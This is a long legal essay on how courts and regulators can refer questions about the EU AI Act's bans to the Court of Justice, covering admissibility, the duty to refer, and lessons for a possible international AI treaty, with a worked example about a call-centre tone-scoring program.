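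In *Syfait e.a.* (2005), the judges ruled that the authority was not a court and so could not refer questions. A minister supervised the authority, and its members had no special protection against dismissal. Its president also ran the secretariat that investigated cases and proposed decisions, so the authority was too close to one side of the dispute. The European Commission could also take over a case at any time, which would prevent the authority from giving a ruling.

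The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than two years after the authority asked its question, and did not answer it. But wholesalers had also sued GlaxoSmithKline in the civil courts, and the Athens Court of Appeal referred much the same questions. In September 2008, more than five and a half years after the authority had asked, the Court of Justice ruled that a dominant company may not try to stop exports by refusing ordinary orders.

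The Court also refused to answer questions from Spain's competition authority in *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Novena)* (2020), which lawyers usually call *Anesco*. The authority was investigating an agreement between port employers and dockworkers' unions when the government issued a decree allowing such agreements. The authority asked whether the agreement broke EU competition law and, if the decree did too, whether it had to ignore the decree. The Court pointed out that the authority opens cases on its own initiative and punishes companies. Unlike a judge whose ruling is under appeal, the authority appears in court as the defendant if a company appeals, and it may withdraw its decision if the company agrees.

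Wolters Kluwer's *National Competition Authorities and Article 267 TFEU*, a blog post about the Spanish case, accepts the point about defending decisions but criticises the result. In Austria, the competition authority investigates and must then bring the case before a court, which can refer a question immediately, whereas in Spain the same question has to wait for an appeal. Whether a doubt about EU law reaches Luxembourg early therefore depends on how a country organises its regulators, which the post argues is arbitrary.

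The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether a market surveillance authority under the AI Act may refer questions to it, but it would almost certainly refuse to answer them. These authorities investigate companies, order products off the market and defend their orders in court. Some are data protection authorities, which are protected from outside pressure because a government cannot easily dismiss their members, but they still act on their own initiative and have to defend the result. Countries where courts impose the fines, as the AI Act allows, may be an exception, because a judge there could refer a question before the company has to pay anything.

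A regulator that cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice is still responsible for applying EU law correctly. In the Spanish tax case, the Court noted that all national authorities must apply EU law and, if necessary, set aside national rules that conflict with it.

### When nobody sues

Officials who are unsure whether the call-centre product that scores employees' alertness infers an emotion have to choose an interpretation and act on it. If they order the product off the market, the company can challenge the order, and the judge who hears the challenge can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The Court considers this sufficient. When it refused to answer the Spanish tax tribunal's questions, it reasoned that two higher courts could hear appeals and refer questions, so EU law would still be interpreted uniformly.

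The preliminary reference works only if somebody goes to court, and a company may have good reasons not to. The product may earn too little in that country to justify the legal fees, or the company may expect to have replaced it before the case ends. A large company might prefer to give up one small market quietly, because an unfavourable ruling in Luxembourg would apply in all 27 member states.

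If the officials decide that the product is lawful, the company has no order to challenge. An employee who thinks the officials are wrong can complain to the authority, but the AI Act gives complainants no express right to go to court if the authority decides not to act. National law may provide one, and in some countries a trade union could sue the employer. Before anyone could complain or sue, they would have to find out that the software was scoring alertness.

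The Court of Justice is therefore likely to see a skewed selection of disputes about the AI bans, mostly from companies that can afford to litigate and think they can win, usually by arguing for a narrower reading. Cases where a regulator wrongly allows something the legislators meant to ban will reach the court much less often, although those mistakes would do the most to undermine a ban meant to prevent serious harm.

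### Asking the Commission instead

Regulators can also get an EU-wide answer from the Commission through the AI Act's Union safeguard procedure. The European Commission's *Article 81* page sets out the rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*. The Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) rewrote much of the enforcement system in July 2026 but did not change this procedure or its deadlines.

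The procedure begins when an authority restricts a product and notifies the Commission and the other member states. For most breaches of the Act, the other authorities have three months to object and the Commission has six months to decide. For the bans in Article 5, the periods are 30 and 60 days. Both periods start at the notification, so if an authority objects on the last day, the Commission has only about a month to decide.

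The neighbouring authority that interprets alertness as the absence of fatigue could therefore object to the order against the call-centre product without bringing a lawsuit. Within two months, the Commission would consult the company and the authority that made the order, and decide whether the order was justified. If it was, every member state would have to take appropriate action, such as ordering the product off its market. If it wasn't, the first authority would have to withdraw the order.

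Under Article 79, an order also counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another authority objects in time, and authorities in other member states must then take similar action. Most member states had still not designated an authority when Soares reported in June 2026. Unless the rest do so soon, an early and perhaps mistaken reading of a ban could spread across the EU because few authorities were able to object.

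The bigger weakness is that only a restriction starts the procedure. An authority that decides to leave a product alone has nothing to notify, so other authorities cannot object to its leniency. They would have to restrict the product themselves and wait for the lenient authority to object.

The Commission is also an unusual choice of interpreter. Its guidelines on the bans are not binding, but it will presumably follow them when it decides whether an order is justified, and that decision binds the member states. Unless a court overrules it, the Commission can impose its own reading on one product at a time, which is more power than the legislators gave it when they asked for guidelines.

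For some products, national authorities no longer make the first decision. Since the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises providers whose AI system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with some exceptions. It is also the sole supervisor of providers of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A companion chatbot running on its developer's own model would normally come under the AI Office. A national authority that suspected the chatbot was manipulating its users could ask the Office to investigate, and the Office would have to say within four months whether it would act.

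Because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, a company that disagrees with its decision goes straight to the EU's own courts. No national judge has to decide whether the Office read the ban correctly, so the usual occasion for a reference does not arise. The EU regulation also lets the Office close a case without a ruling by accepting a company's promises and making them binding, in which case users would never learn whether the chatbot had broken the ban.

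Employers who use a company's chatbot still answer to national authorities. If an employer used one to judge the mood of its staff, the national authority would decide whether the employer had broken the ban on inferring emotions, while the AI Office would decide whether the chatbot's developer had. The two could disagree about what counts as an emotion when examining the same software.

### Letting regulators vote

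Data protection authorities can settle disagreements by vote. When a company processes personal data in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead and sends the others a draft decision. If the others object and the authorities cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists of the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Its decision binds all the authorities involved.

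Article 65 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets short deadlines. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two if the matter is complex. If it still has no decision, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. The lead authority must then issue its final decision within a month.

One of these votes concerned WhatsApp. Ireland's authority had investigated whether the company told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Other authorities objected to the Irish draft decision, and in July 2021 the Board found additional infringements and told Ireland to raise the fine. Ireland imposed fines of 225 million euros three weeks later, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's digest of its February 2026 case law. WhatsApp challenged Ireland's decision in an Irish court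 and the Board's decision in the General Court, the first court to hear most cases that companies bring against EU bodies.

The General Court refused to hear the case because the Board's decision was only a step towards Ireland's final decision and could not be enforced directly against WhatsApp. On 10 February 2026, in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (C-97/23 P), the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that the Board's decision bound the national authorities and was the Board's final position on the questions before it. The decision also directly concerned WhatsApp, because Ireland could not depart from it on those points. The General Court must now consider whether the Board was right, more than four years after the fine.

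Companies can therefore challenge a binding decision by the Board directly, without persuading a national judge to refer a question. They have two months to do so, which in this case ran from the day the Board published the decision on its website. Under older case law, a company that clearly could have brought such a challenge but missed the deadline may not dispute the decision's validity later in a national court. Lawyers will probably advise their clients to sue in both the national and EU courts, as WhatsApp did. The Court expects the national judge then to wait for the result in Luxembourg, unless a reference about the decision's validity seems warranted.

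The AI Act has no equivalent vote, and its board of member state representatives can only advise. The data protection model is attractive for a red-line treaty because the regulator in a developer's home country would often be the most lenient, and the others could outvote it. For the same reason, the countries with the most advanced developers would probably hold out for something closer to MIRI's drafts, which propose giving both the United States and China a seat on the body that decides.

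### Whom a treaty should let in

Allowing only courts to refer questions keeps out most idle and purely political ones. A judge who refers a question has usually heard both sides, has facts to work with and needs the answer to decide a case. The disadvantage is that the central court never sees disputes that nobody litigates.

Strict independence rules would cause more trouble in a world treaty than in the EU. Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so they would probably fail the test that the Spanish tax tribunal failed. If the treaty copied that test, no court in China, one of the two leading AI powers, could ask what a red line meant. Without the test, a government could have its courts ask only the questions it liked. Even in the EU, governments have sometimes put pressure on judges who make references.

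Letting regulators refer questions would bring in many of the missing ones, and some agencies in the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, can already do so. This seems unlikely to overload a court that interprets only a few AI prohibitions, at least at first. If a treaty had sixty parties and each one's regulator sent a question every other year, the court would receive thirty a year. The usual worry about workload is based on the Court of Justice, which already receives hundreds of references a year and could receive a good many more if every regulator could ask.

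Independence is a more serious concern. A regulator that takes orders from a minister could ask about foreign products and never about domestic ones. It could also pick the most unpleasant product on the market as its test case, to get a broad ruling that then applies to harmless ones. But regulators do not always do what their governments want. Spain's competition authority asked whether it had to ignore its own government's decree, a question that a government-controlled regulator would be unlikely to raise.

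A treaty could reduce these risks by letting regulators ask through a court, as Irish data protection law does. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a data protection authority that doubts the validity of a Commission decision must be able to take those doubts to a national court, which can then refer the question. Ireland's regulator did this in 2016 over Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. It had not fined Facebook or made a final decision. The Irish High Court heard both Facebook and Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaint had started the dispute, and in 2018 it referred questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them in 2020.

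That right covers only doubts about validity, but a treaty could extend it to doubts about what a prohibition means. An independent judge would check that the question arose from a real product and that the company had a chance to correct the facts. The process could be slow, since the Irish case took four years. For urgent cases, the treaty could add something like the AI Act's safeguard procedure, so that a provisional answer applied after 60 days while the central court considered the question. Regulators in other countries should also be able to challenge a decision not to act against a product, which the AI Act does not let them do.

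Companies should probably not have direct access to the central court. Developers would like to know whether a product is legal before they launch it, and each could ask about every new version. The number of questions would then depend on how many products companies could think up, and large developers would soon learn exactly how close to a ban they could build. A technical office that gives provisional guidance would serve developers better, if they could challenge its answers in court.

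The most useful right for citizens would be to challenge a regulator that does nothing. Schrems complained to the Irish regulator in 2013, while still a student, and it refused to investigate. He challenged the refusal in the High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent data to the United States. A similar right would have let an employee at the call centre ask a judge what "emotions" means, even if the company and the regulator were content to leave the question alone.

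Developers, national regulators and citizens could do little about a secret military project. The developer would have no reason to sue, the regulator might have no authority over the armed forces, and citizens would not know that the project existed. If a treaty's prohibitions covered such projects, another government or the treaty's own inspectors would need the right to ask the central court what a prohibition meant, and they would often have to ask without knowing all the facts.

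## Writing a question the court can answer

A judge who is entitled to ask the Court of Justice about an AI ban may still get no answer, because the Court rejects inadmissible requests. Since December 2025 it has turned down two requests from judges in Sofia and one from a judge in Vienna. An Advocate General has also advised it not to answer half of the first request about generative AI. Better drafting might have got some of these questions answered, though not all of them.

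### What the Court needs to know

The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the conditions for a reference in its recommendations to national courts, *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024). A real dispute must be pending before the national judge, because the Court's task is to help courts decide cases, not to give opinions on general or hypothetical questions. The judge must need the answer to decide that dispute. The request must describe the facts and the relevant national law, and explain how the EU rule bears on the case and why the judge is unsure what it means. The question must concern the meaning or validity of EU law, because the Court does not interpret national law or settle disputed facts.

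The judge chooses when to ask, but should wait until the facts and legal issues are clear enough to describe. The Court suggests that it may help to hear both sides first. About ten pages are often enough for the request. The Court translates the request but not its annexes, so if the judge explains how an AI system works only in an annexed expert report, most governments that want to comment will have to read that explanation in its original language, which might be Bulgarian or Hungarian. The questions must also make sense to someone who hasn't read the rest of the request.

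The Court is fairly flexible about how a judge words a question. *Vade mecum* (Szpunar, 2025), a short guide by the Court's First Advocate General, includes a question that the judges rewrote. In *Alchaster*, Ireland's Supreme Court had to decide whether to send a man to Britain to face terrorism charges, although Britain had tightened its early-release rules since the alleged offences. Its question listed eight considerations. The Court of Justice reduced them to whether an Irish judge must assess the risk of an unlawful punishment before deciding whether to surrender him.

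The Court cannot make up for missing facts in the same way. In December 2025 it rejected a request from Sofia's administrative court as manifestly inadmissible. The request arose from a dispute between the supermarket chain Lidl and the tax authorities, and it lacked sufficient detail, according to the official notice (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

### Questions that would not change the result

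On 19 November 2026, in *Spielerschutz Sigma* (C-683/24), the Court refused to answer a Vienna judge's question because the judge did not need the answer. Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian company, funds lawsuits by gamblers to reclaim their losses from online casinos that have a Maltese licence but no Austrian one. In 2023 Malta barred its courts from enforcing such judgments. The company asked a legal adviser about the new law, and she replied that it plainly breached EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. A Maltese court then applied it. The company sued the adviser in Vienna to recover her fee and its losses on cases it had funded after her advice, and the judge asked the Court whether Malta's law was compatible with EU law.

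The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026) explains why the Court declined to answer. Under Austrian law, an adviser is not liable for a wrong opinion if it was at least reasonably defensible when she gave it. The Vienna judge could therefore decide the case without knowing whether Malta had broken EU law. If an AI company sued its lawyers for telling it that its chatbot was not manipulative, the Court would probably also decline to rule on whether the chatbot was manipulative, at least if the case came from a country with a similar rule on liability.

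Some of the questions in the generative AI case, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), may fail for a similar reason. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, sued Google in Budapest over its Gemini chatbot. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the dispute as being about an unauthorised summary of an article on relocating dolphins. EU law gives press publishers a right over how their publications are used online. The company argued that Google had infringed this right by training Gemini's language models on its articles and by reproducing the articles in Gemini's answers. The Budapest court sent two questions about training and two about the answers.

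The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026) advised the Court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing in the case supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. In Szpunar's view, even if Google had done so, training is not an online use of a press publication, so the right the publisher relied on would not apply.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considered the questions about Gemini's answers admissible. He explained that Gemini can collect material from the web in real time and often retrieves press articles when a user asks about the news. He thought it had presumably retrieved the publisher's articles this way. He regarded this as an online use that the law does not obviously exempt, so the judge in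 Budapest needs to know whether it infringes the publisher's right.

Szpunar then discussed training anyway, in an unusually long opinion, and warned that some of his views on it were provisional. Companies waiting for guidance will find the discussion useful, but they cannot rely on it, because the judges are free to disagree with him about both admissibility and copyright. The judges had not yet ruled in mid-November 2026, when Schrepel discussed the opinion in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026).

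Szpunar's reasoning about evidence should worry the drafters of an AI treaty, because developers hold nearly all the records of how they trained a model. If a treaty limited what developers may do in training, a claimant who suspected a breach could seldom offer much evidence of it, and the central court might never get to interpret the limit. The drafters would need to provide for inspectors or require developers to show their training records to the national judge.

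Requiring a real dispute is also awkward when a ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The court might not decide whether forty running copies of an AI agent count as autonomous replication until the copies are already running. A treaty could avoid this by requiring developers to apply for permission before releasing certain systems. If a regulator refused, the developer could challenge the refusal in court, and the judge would have a real dispute to decide before the system was released.

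### Seventeen questions from Sofia

The first references about the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court. In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech reports that he argued the company's automatic calculation of its charges fell under Article 86 of the AI Act. That article entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates strictly but does not ban.

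In November 2024 the court sent 17 questions, which the Official Journal of the European Union sets out in full in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Seven cite the AI Act. One is whether a judge may demand the source code and "black box data" behind the bills. Another is whether companies that use automated decisions in consumer contracts must involve lawyers with high ethical standards. Most of the remaining questions concern the fee for ending the contract early, for example whether the company may base it on the standard price when the customer was paying a promotional one.

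Article 86 was not due to apply until 2 August 2026, more than twenty months after the request. It also covers only high-risk systems, and none of the 17 questions was about whether a billing program is one. A judge who wanted to know about the right to an explanation would have done better to ask that first.

In July 2025 the same court sent another request in a case between the same parties, which the Court of Justice rejected that December as manifestly inadmissible. *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) lists what the request lacked, including the judge's reasons for needing an answer and an explanation of how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law. The request with the 17 questions was apparently still undecided in May 2026, when *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) described it and one other as the first to invoke the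 Act's substantive rules. Smith thought neither could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet".

The other request came from the same Sofia court, in a dispute between two insurers (C-245/25). An expert had prepared a report with software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The judge sent ten questions. One is whether a court may rely on such a report if the software was not meant for the EU market. It cites Article 101 of the EU Treaty, which prohibits cartels and has no obvious connection to the question.

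EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, reduces the ten questions to three: whether the Act covers software that helps an expert rather than a judge, how much explanation Article 86 requires, and whether a court can ask about any of this yet. The judge raised the last point openly, asking whether a national court may refer a question about provisions that do not yet apply when the regulation itself is in force. EU Law Radar warns that a yes would let judges bring EU laws into disputes sooner than the legislators intended.

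An AI treaty would probably give developers time to prepare for a ban, so its drafters should specify whether courts can refer questions about the ban before it takes effect. Developers and regulators need to know what the ban means during that period, while developers can still redesign products cheaply. But no court can punish anyone for breaking the ban until it starts, so few cases will depend on the answer before then. A reasonable compromise would be to allow early questions only where a judge must decide something that extends past the start date, such as a five-year contract to supply a system.

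No reference about the bans in Article 5 seems to have reached the Court by early December 2026, so the next example is invented.

### A worked example: scoring an employee's tone of voice

Suppose a company sells call centres a program that analyses employees' speech on phone calls. It measures the pitch, loudness and pace of each employee's voice and combines them into a "warmth" score from 0 to 100. It also transcribes the call and scores the words separately for politeness. One call centre uses both scores to set bonuses. The market surveillance authority decides that the program infers emotions at work, orders the company to stop selling it and imposes a fine. The company challenges the order and the fine before an administrative court.

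The company argues that warmth is a quality of sound, not a feeling, because a bored employee can sound warm. The authority replies that employers buy the program to find out which staff are irritated with customers.

The judge might start with the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which do not bind courts. The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, to include an angry attitude. Detecting that someone has raised their voice is not emotion recognition, but concluding from it that the person is angry is. As an example of a prohibited practice, the Commission describes a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The same call centre may track its customers' anger without breaking this ban.

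The Commission thinks the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face or way of typing, and not inferences from written words. But the ban does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the ban does not use, so that the ban matches other parts of the Act. Its example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article, whereas a transcript comes from someone's voice. Its call-centre examples also do not cover a score that names no emotion. The judge therefore has good reasons to be unsure whether the ban applies.

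A judge in a hurry might send this question:

> Does the AI Act prohibit this program, was the authority right to order the company to stop selling it, and would it be lawful to use the program only for training staff?

The Court of Justice would have trouble with every part of this question. Whether the Act prohibits this program depends partly on what the program does, which the national judge has to establish. The question does not cite an article of the Act or describe the program, so nobody could understand it without reading the rest of the request. Whether the authority was right also depends on national law, for example on whether officials gave the company a chance to respond before issuing the order.

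The part about training is hypothetical, because the call centre uses the scores for bonuses. The European Commission would allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results never reach the personnel department and have no effect on the person's job. A court might disagree, because the ban makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. But the answer would not help this judge, so the question should wait for a case about a call centre that uses the program only for training.

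To repair the request, the judge first hears the parties' experts and makes findings about what the program measures and how the call centre uses the scores. The request then sets these out in a few pages, along with the national rules on orders and fines. It gives both sides' interpretations of "infer emotions" and explains why the Commission's guidelines do not remove the doubt. The judge may also suggest an answer. The questions could then read:

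> 1. Does an AI system "infer emotions" within the meaning of Article 5(1)(f) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 if it uses the pitch, loudness and pace of an employee's voice to score how warm the employee sounds, without naming any emotion?
>
> 2. Does that provision apply to an AI system that infers an employee's emotions solely from a written transcript of what the employee said?

The judge needs both answers because the order covers both scores, and the judge could uphold it for one and annul it for the other. But the question about transcripts assumes that a politeness score can reveal an emotion. If the judge has already found that the score only counts words such as "please" and "sorry", the Court may reasonably call that question hypothetical.

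| Matter in dispute | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Whether a score can infer an emotion without naming one | Central court |
| Whether the ban covers inferences from text alone | Central court |
| What the program measures and how well its scores track people's moods | National court |
| Whether the call centre uses the scores for bonuses | National court |
| Whether officials followed national procedure | National court |
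| Whether the order stands and how large the fine should be | National court |

Suppose the Court of Justice replies that a system infers emotions if its purpose is to assess how a speaker feels from features of their voice, whatever the seller calls the result. Suppose it also says that the ban does not cover systems that analyse only text. The national judge would still have to decide what the warmth score is for. If the company promises managers in its brochure that they can "spot irritated agents early", it will probably lose on that point. The judge might then uphold the order against the warmth score, annul it for the politeness score and reduce the fine. If the Court of Justice ruled instead that a warmth score of this kind does infer emotions, the judge would have little left to decide except the fine.

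### Disputed technical facts

The Court of Justice relies on the national judge's description of the facts, so a mistake about how a system works can influence a ruling that then applies in all 27 member states. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* calls the reference in the Gemini case "factually murky" and urges the Court to be cautious. It also warns that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive people of some of the benefits of AI.

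At the hearing, the judges in Luxembourg had to ask about the technology themselves. Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, reports that one judge pressed Google's lawyers on whether chatbots may memorise text. A lawyer for Google admitted that nobody could completely rule this out, but said there was no evidence that the model in this case had reproduced particular articles. The court in Budapest would have done better to hear experts on that before it sent its questions.

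Schrepel counted 34 premises about the market in the Advocate General's opinion, 18 of them without a source. No competition authority has found that publishers can bargain with Google, which is the central premise. An assumption that nobody tested in the national court can therefore still affect the advice the judges receive.

If experts disagree about how a program works, the national judge can order a test before referring a question. In the call-centre case, actors could read the same script in different moods while an engineer kept the volume constant. If the warmth score rose and fell with the actors' moods, it would be hard to argue that the program only measures loudness.

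If testing doesn't settle the matter, the judge can ask a conditional question, such as what the ban means if the score does follow an employee's mood. In *Preliminary ruling references*, a set of training slides for judges, Düsterhaus (2025) notes that a request must contain findings of fact or, "at the very least, an account of the facts" behind the questions. This seems to leave room for an assumption if the judge has some evidence for it. Szpunar thought there was no such evidence behind the questions about training Gemini.

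The assumption behind a conditional question may turn out to be wrong, in which case the parties have waited for an answer that does not help them. Conditional questions are worth that risk mainly when the technical dispute would be slow or expensive to resolve, and when the answer would be useful to other courts.

### A model that changes while the question is pending

The company could easily release two or three new versions of its program before the Court of Justice answers. If the company removes the warmth score and the authority withdraws both the order and the fine, there is nothing left to decide. The national judge must then inform the Court promptly, and the Court will normally close the case without explaining what the ban means.

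The Court of Justice of the European Union did not answer the questions in *Čurilla* (C-797/24), because changed circumstances had left them without a purpose. Its *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 November 2025* (2025) treats similar disputes before the same national court as irrelevant. The Court recommends that judges join similar cases before they refer. If one company then settles, the Court can still answer for the others.

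A dispute about a fine should continue after the company updates its AI system, because the judge still has to decide whether the old version broke the ban. This is true even if the company has since deleted that version from every call centre in the country. A dispute about an order to stop selling a product is more likely to end without a ruling, especially if the company agrees to stop. Regulators who want a ruling on a new ban are therefore more likely to get one from a case about past conduct.

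The judge's questions should describe what the program does, without tying them to a version number. The answer will then also apply to the next version if it calculates the same score from the same features of the voice. The judge should also order the company to preserve the version in dispute, because many products run on a model that another company supplies and may update without telling anyone. After such an update, an expert could no longer repeat the tests.

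A company may also use these rules tactically. If the Advocate General proposes a broad reading of a ban, a developer that sells forty products might settle with the regulator over one of them before the judges can adopt that reading. A treaty could let the central court finish a case after the parties settle, as long as other pending disputes depend on the answer. That would bring the court closer to giving abstract opinions, and it would have to rule without parties who still had a stake in the result. Even so, the power seems worth having for a short list of bans that apply to many similar products.

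### Trade secrets and state secrets

Many people learn about a case when a court refers it. According to Klages, they include the parties, the member states, the EU institutions concerned, the other countries of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the authority that supervises how those three apply the area's rules. All of them can inspect the national case file at the Court unless the referring judge directs otherwise. The Court also publishes the written arguments once a case has closed, unless their author objects within three months of the judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

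The company that sells the tone-scoring program would not want competitors to learn exactly how it combines pitch, loudness and pace. The national judge can protect that information by describing the program in general terms, leaving the formula out of the request and restricting access to the file. The Court of Justice does not need the source code to decide what "infer emotions" means, so trade secrets should seldom prevent a judge from referring the question.

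The national court may need the source code, however, to establish how the program works. The judge in *Yettel Bulgaria* wanted to know how the program behind the telecoms company's bills worked, and the dispute between the two insurers raises the same problem. One question in the insurers' case is whether an expert who relies on AI must fully explain the algorithm. EU Law Radar argues that requiring a full explanation would keep proprietary software out of court, because no seller would agree to disclose so much, but that without this requirement, the terms of the seller's licence would determine how much the expert can explain. Courts could avoid both results by showing the code to a neutral expert who has promised to keep it secret.

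State secrets would be a bigger problem for a treaty that covered military systems. A national judge might have to decide whether an AI agent on a navy's network had replicated autonomously. No navy would accept the EU's rules in such a case, because every other participating government would receive an account of what the agent did and could ask to see the file.

The judge could instead send a question that reveals very little, such as whether starting another session of a model on the same machine counts as replication, and give the facts only to the central court in a sealed file. The other governments could then comment on what "replication" means, but they could not check whether the dispute was real or whether the judge had described the agent accurately.

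Britain uses special advocates for a similar purpose in some national security cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue against the government on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. An AI treaty could provide for such lawyers to challenge what a government puts in a sealed file. But the leading AI powers would probably insist on choosing what goes in the file, and the court might then have to interpret the ban based on a very flattering description of the agent.

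## Deciding when a court must ask

A first-instance judge who is unsure whether a tone-scoring program infers emotions may ask the Court of Justice or decide alone. If the case reaches the country's highest administrative court, the judges there must ask. Article 267 treats the two courts differently because nobody can appeal against the highest court's mistakes, and other judges in the country will probably follow them. Since 1977 the Court of Justice has said the duty is meant to stop any member state from building up case law that conflicts with EU law.

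A court's duty to refer depends on whether the parties can appeal in the particular case. If a country allows no appeal against small fines, even a junior local judge who hears a dispute over one is a court of last instance and must refer.

### A dispute over wool

The exceptions to the duty to refer come from *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982), since the Treaty lists none. In that case, Italian textile firms objected to a health inspection charge on imported wool. They argued, among other things, that an EU regulation on farm products had displaced the Italian law behind the charge. The health ministry replied that the regulation did not cover wool, and that this was too obvious to need a reference. Italy's Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether an obvious answer released it from the duty.

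The firms wanted no exceptions to the duty to refer, because supreme courts might use any discretion to obstruct EU law. The Danish government objected that judges would then have to refer whatever a litigant asked them to, which would turn the procedure into a remedy for private parties. The Commission thought a court could decide alone if the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience".

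The Court of Justice accepted three exceptions, now called the *CILFIT* exceptions. A court of last instance need not refer a question if it is irrelevant to the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already answered it, or if the answer is so obvious that it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The third exception is much narrower than the Commission's version, because judges may rely on it only if they are sure that the Court of Justice and courts in every other member state would find the answer just as obvious.

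Few judges can claim to know what is obvious to colleagues in 26 other countries who read the rule in other languages. Advocate General Wahl wrote in 2015 that finding a truly obvious case was about as likely as meeting a unicorn. In 2021 Advocate General Bobek asked whether courts were really supposed to compare all the language versions. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral* (Fajdiga, 2026) quotes his further remark that nobody seemed to be following the Court's guidance, which Bobek attributed to self-preservation. Fahringer (2023) also describes national courts frequently settling unclear points of EU law themselves, often to the frustration of the parties.

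If courts took the test literally, they would refer nearly every serious dispute about an AI ban that reached a court of last instance to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on Article 5 of the AI Act, so no court can rely on an earlier ruling. And once authorities in two countries have read "emotions" differently, a supreme court will struggle to argue that the word's meaning is obvious to everyone.

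### Refusals now need reasons

Bobek wanted the Court of Justice to rewrite the exceptions. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (October 2021), the judges kept them but made them easier to apply. A court of last instance does not have to study every language version, but it must consider differences it knows about and take particular care when it knows that other courts disagree about the rule. In return, it must give reasons when it decides not to refer. Fahringer thinks this brings the doctrine closer to what national courts were already doing and makes those courts more open about it.

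Slovenia's Supreme Court soon tested the new duty. It hears only appeals that raise an important legal question, and it used to reject the rest without explanation. In 2022 the Constitutional Court annulled one of these rejections because the Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. The Supreme Court then made a reference to the EU court, which Fajdiga describes as an apparent attempt to get around the Constitutional Court's ruling.

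In *Kubera* (October 2024), the Court of Justice held that a supreme court must consider whether it has to refer even when it is only deciding whether to hear an appeal. It did not adopt Advocate General Emiliou's proposal to limit the duty to cases where a party expressly asks for a reference and shows that the rule has more than one plausible meaning. When the Slovenian court resumed the case in January 2025, it gave reasons but also ruled that the duty arises only if a party explicitly proposes a question. Fajdiga points out that this contradicts *Kubera*.

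The Court of Justice was blunter in *Case C-767/23, Remling* (24 March 2026). A Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch had applied to live in the Netherlands, and the authorities refused because he already had a Spanish residence permit. The Dutch Council of State thought the case law clearly answered his argument about EU law. It planned to dismiss his appeal with a standard formula, as Dutch law allows, without naming an exception to the duty to refer. The Court of Justice ruled that a court of last instance must always give specific and concrete reasons why an exception applies, even if nobody has asked for a reference, as long as a party relies on EU law or the court has to raise it by itself.

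How much the judges must explain depends on which exception they rely on. If the question is irrelevant, a short explanation is usually enough. If the Court of Justice has already answered an identical question, they can cite that answer. If they think the meaning is obvious, they normally have to explain why other courts would find it equally obvious, though they needn't prove this in detail. They can also adopt a lower court's reasons, provided that court explained which exception applied. Courts may still reject an appeal on purely procedural grounds, for example because it arrived late.

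After *Remling*, a supreme court that wanted to clear the tone-scoring program without a reference could no longer write that the appeal raised nothing of general interest. It might instead write that the program only counts the words "please" and "sorry", so the case would end the same way whatever "emotions" meant. The regulator and the public could then check whether that was true.

The Dutch court had warned that explanations would take up its time. From 2020 to 2023 its immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits, 85% of them with summary reasons. If each judgment with summary reasons had taken another half hour, the chamber would have spent about 1,200 extra hours a year, less than one full-time job. The half hour is a guess. Judges will need longer when they find, while writing, that the answer isn't obvious, but finding this out is a good reason to require explanations.

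### What happens if a court does not ask

*Köbler* (2003) established that a member state may have to compensate people for a breach of EU law by a court of last instance. Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Austria, wanted his years at universities in other member states to count towards a salary supplement. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court withdrew a reference it had already made and ruled against him. The Court of Justice found that the Austrian judges got EU law wrong, but not manifestly enough for Austria to have to pay. Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, thinks this kind of liability has so far been more an academic construct than an effective remedy.

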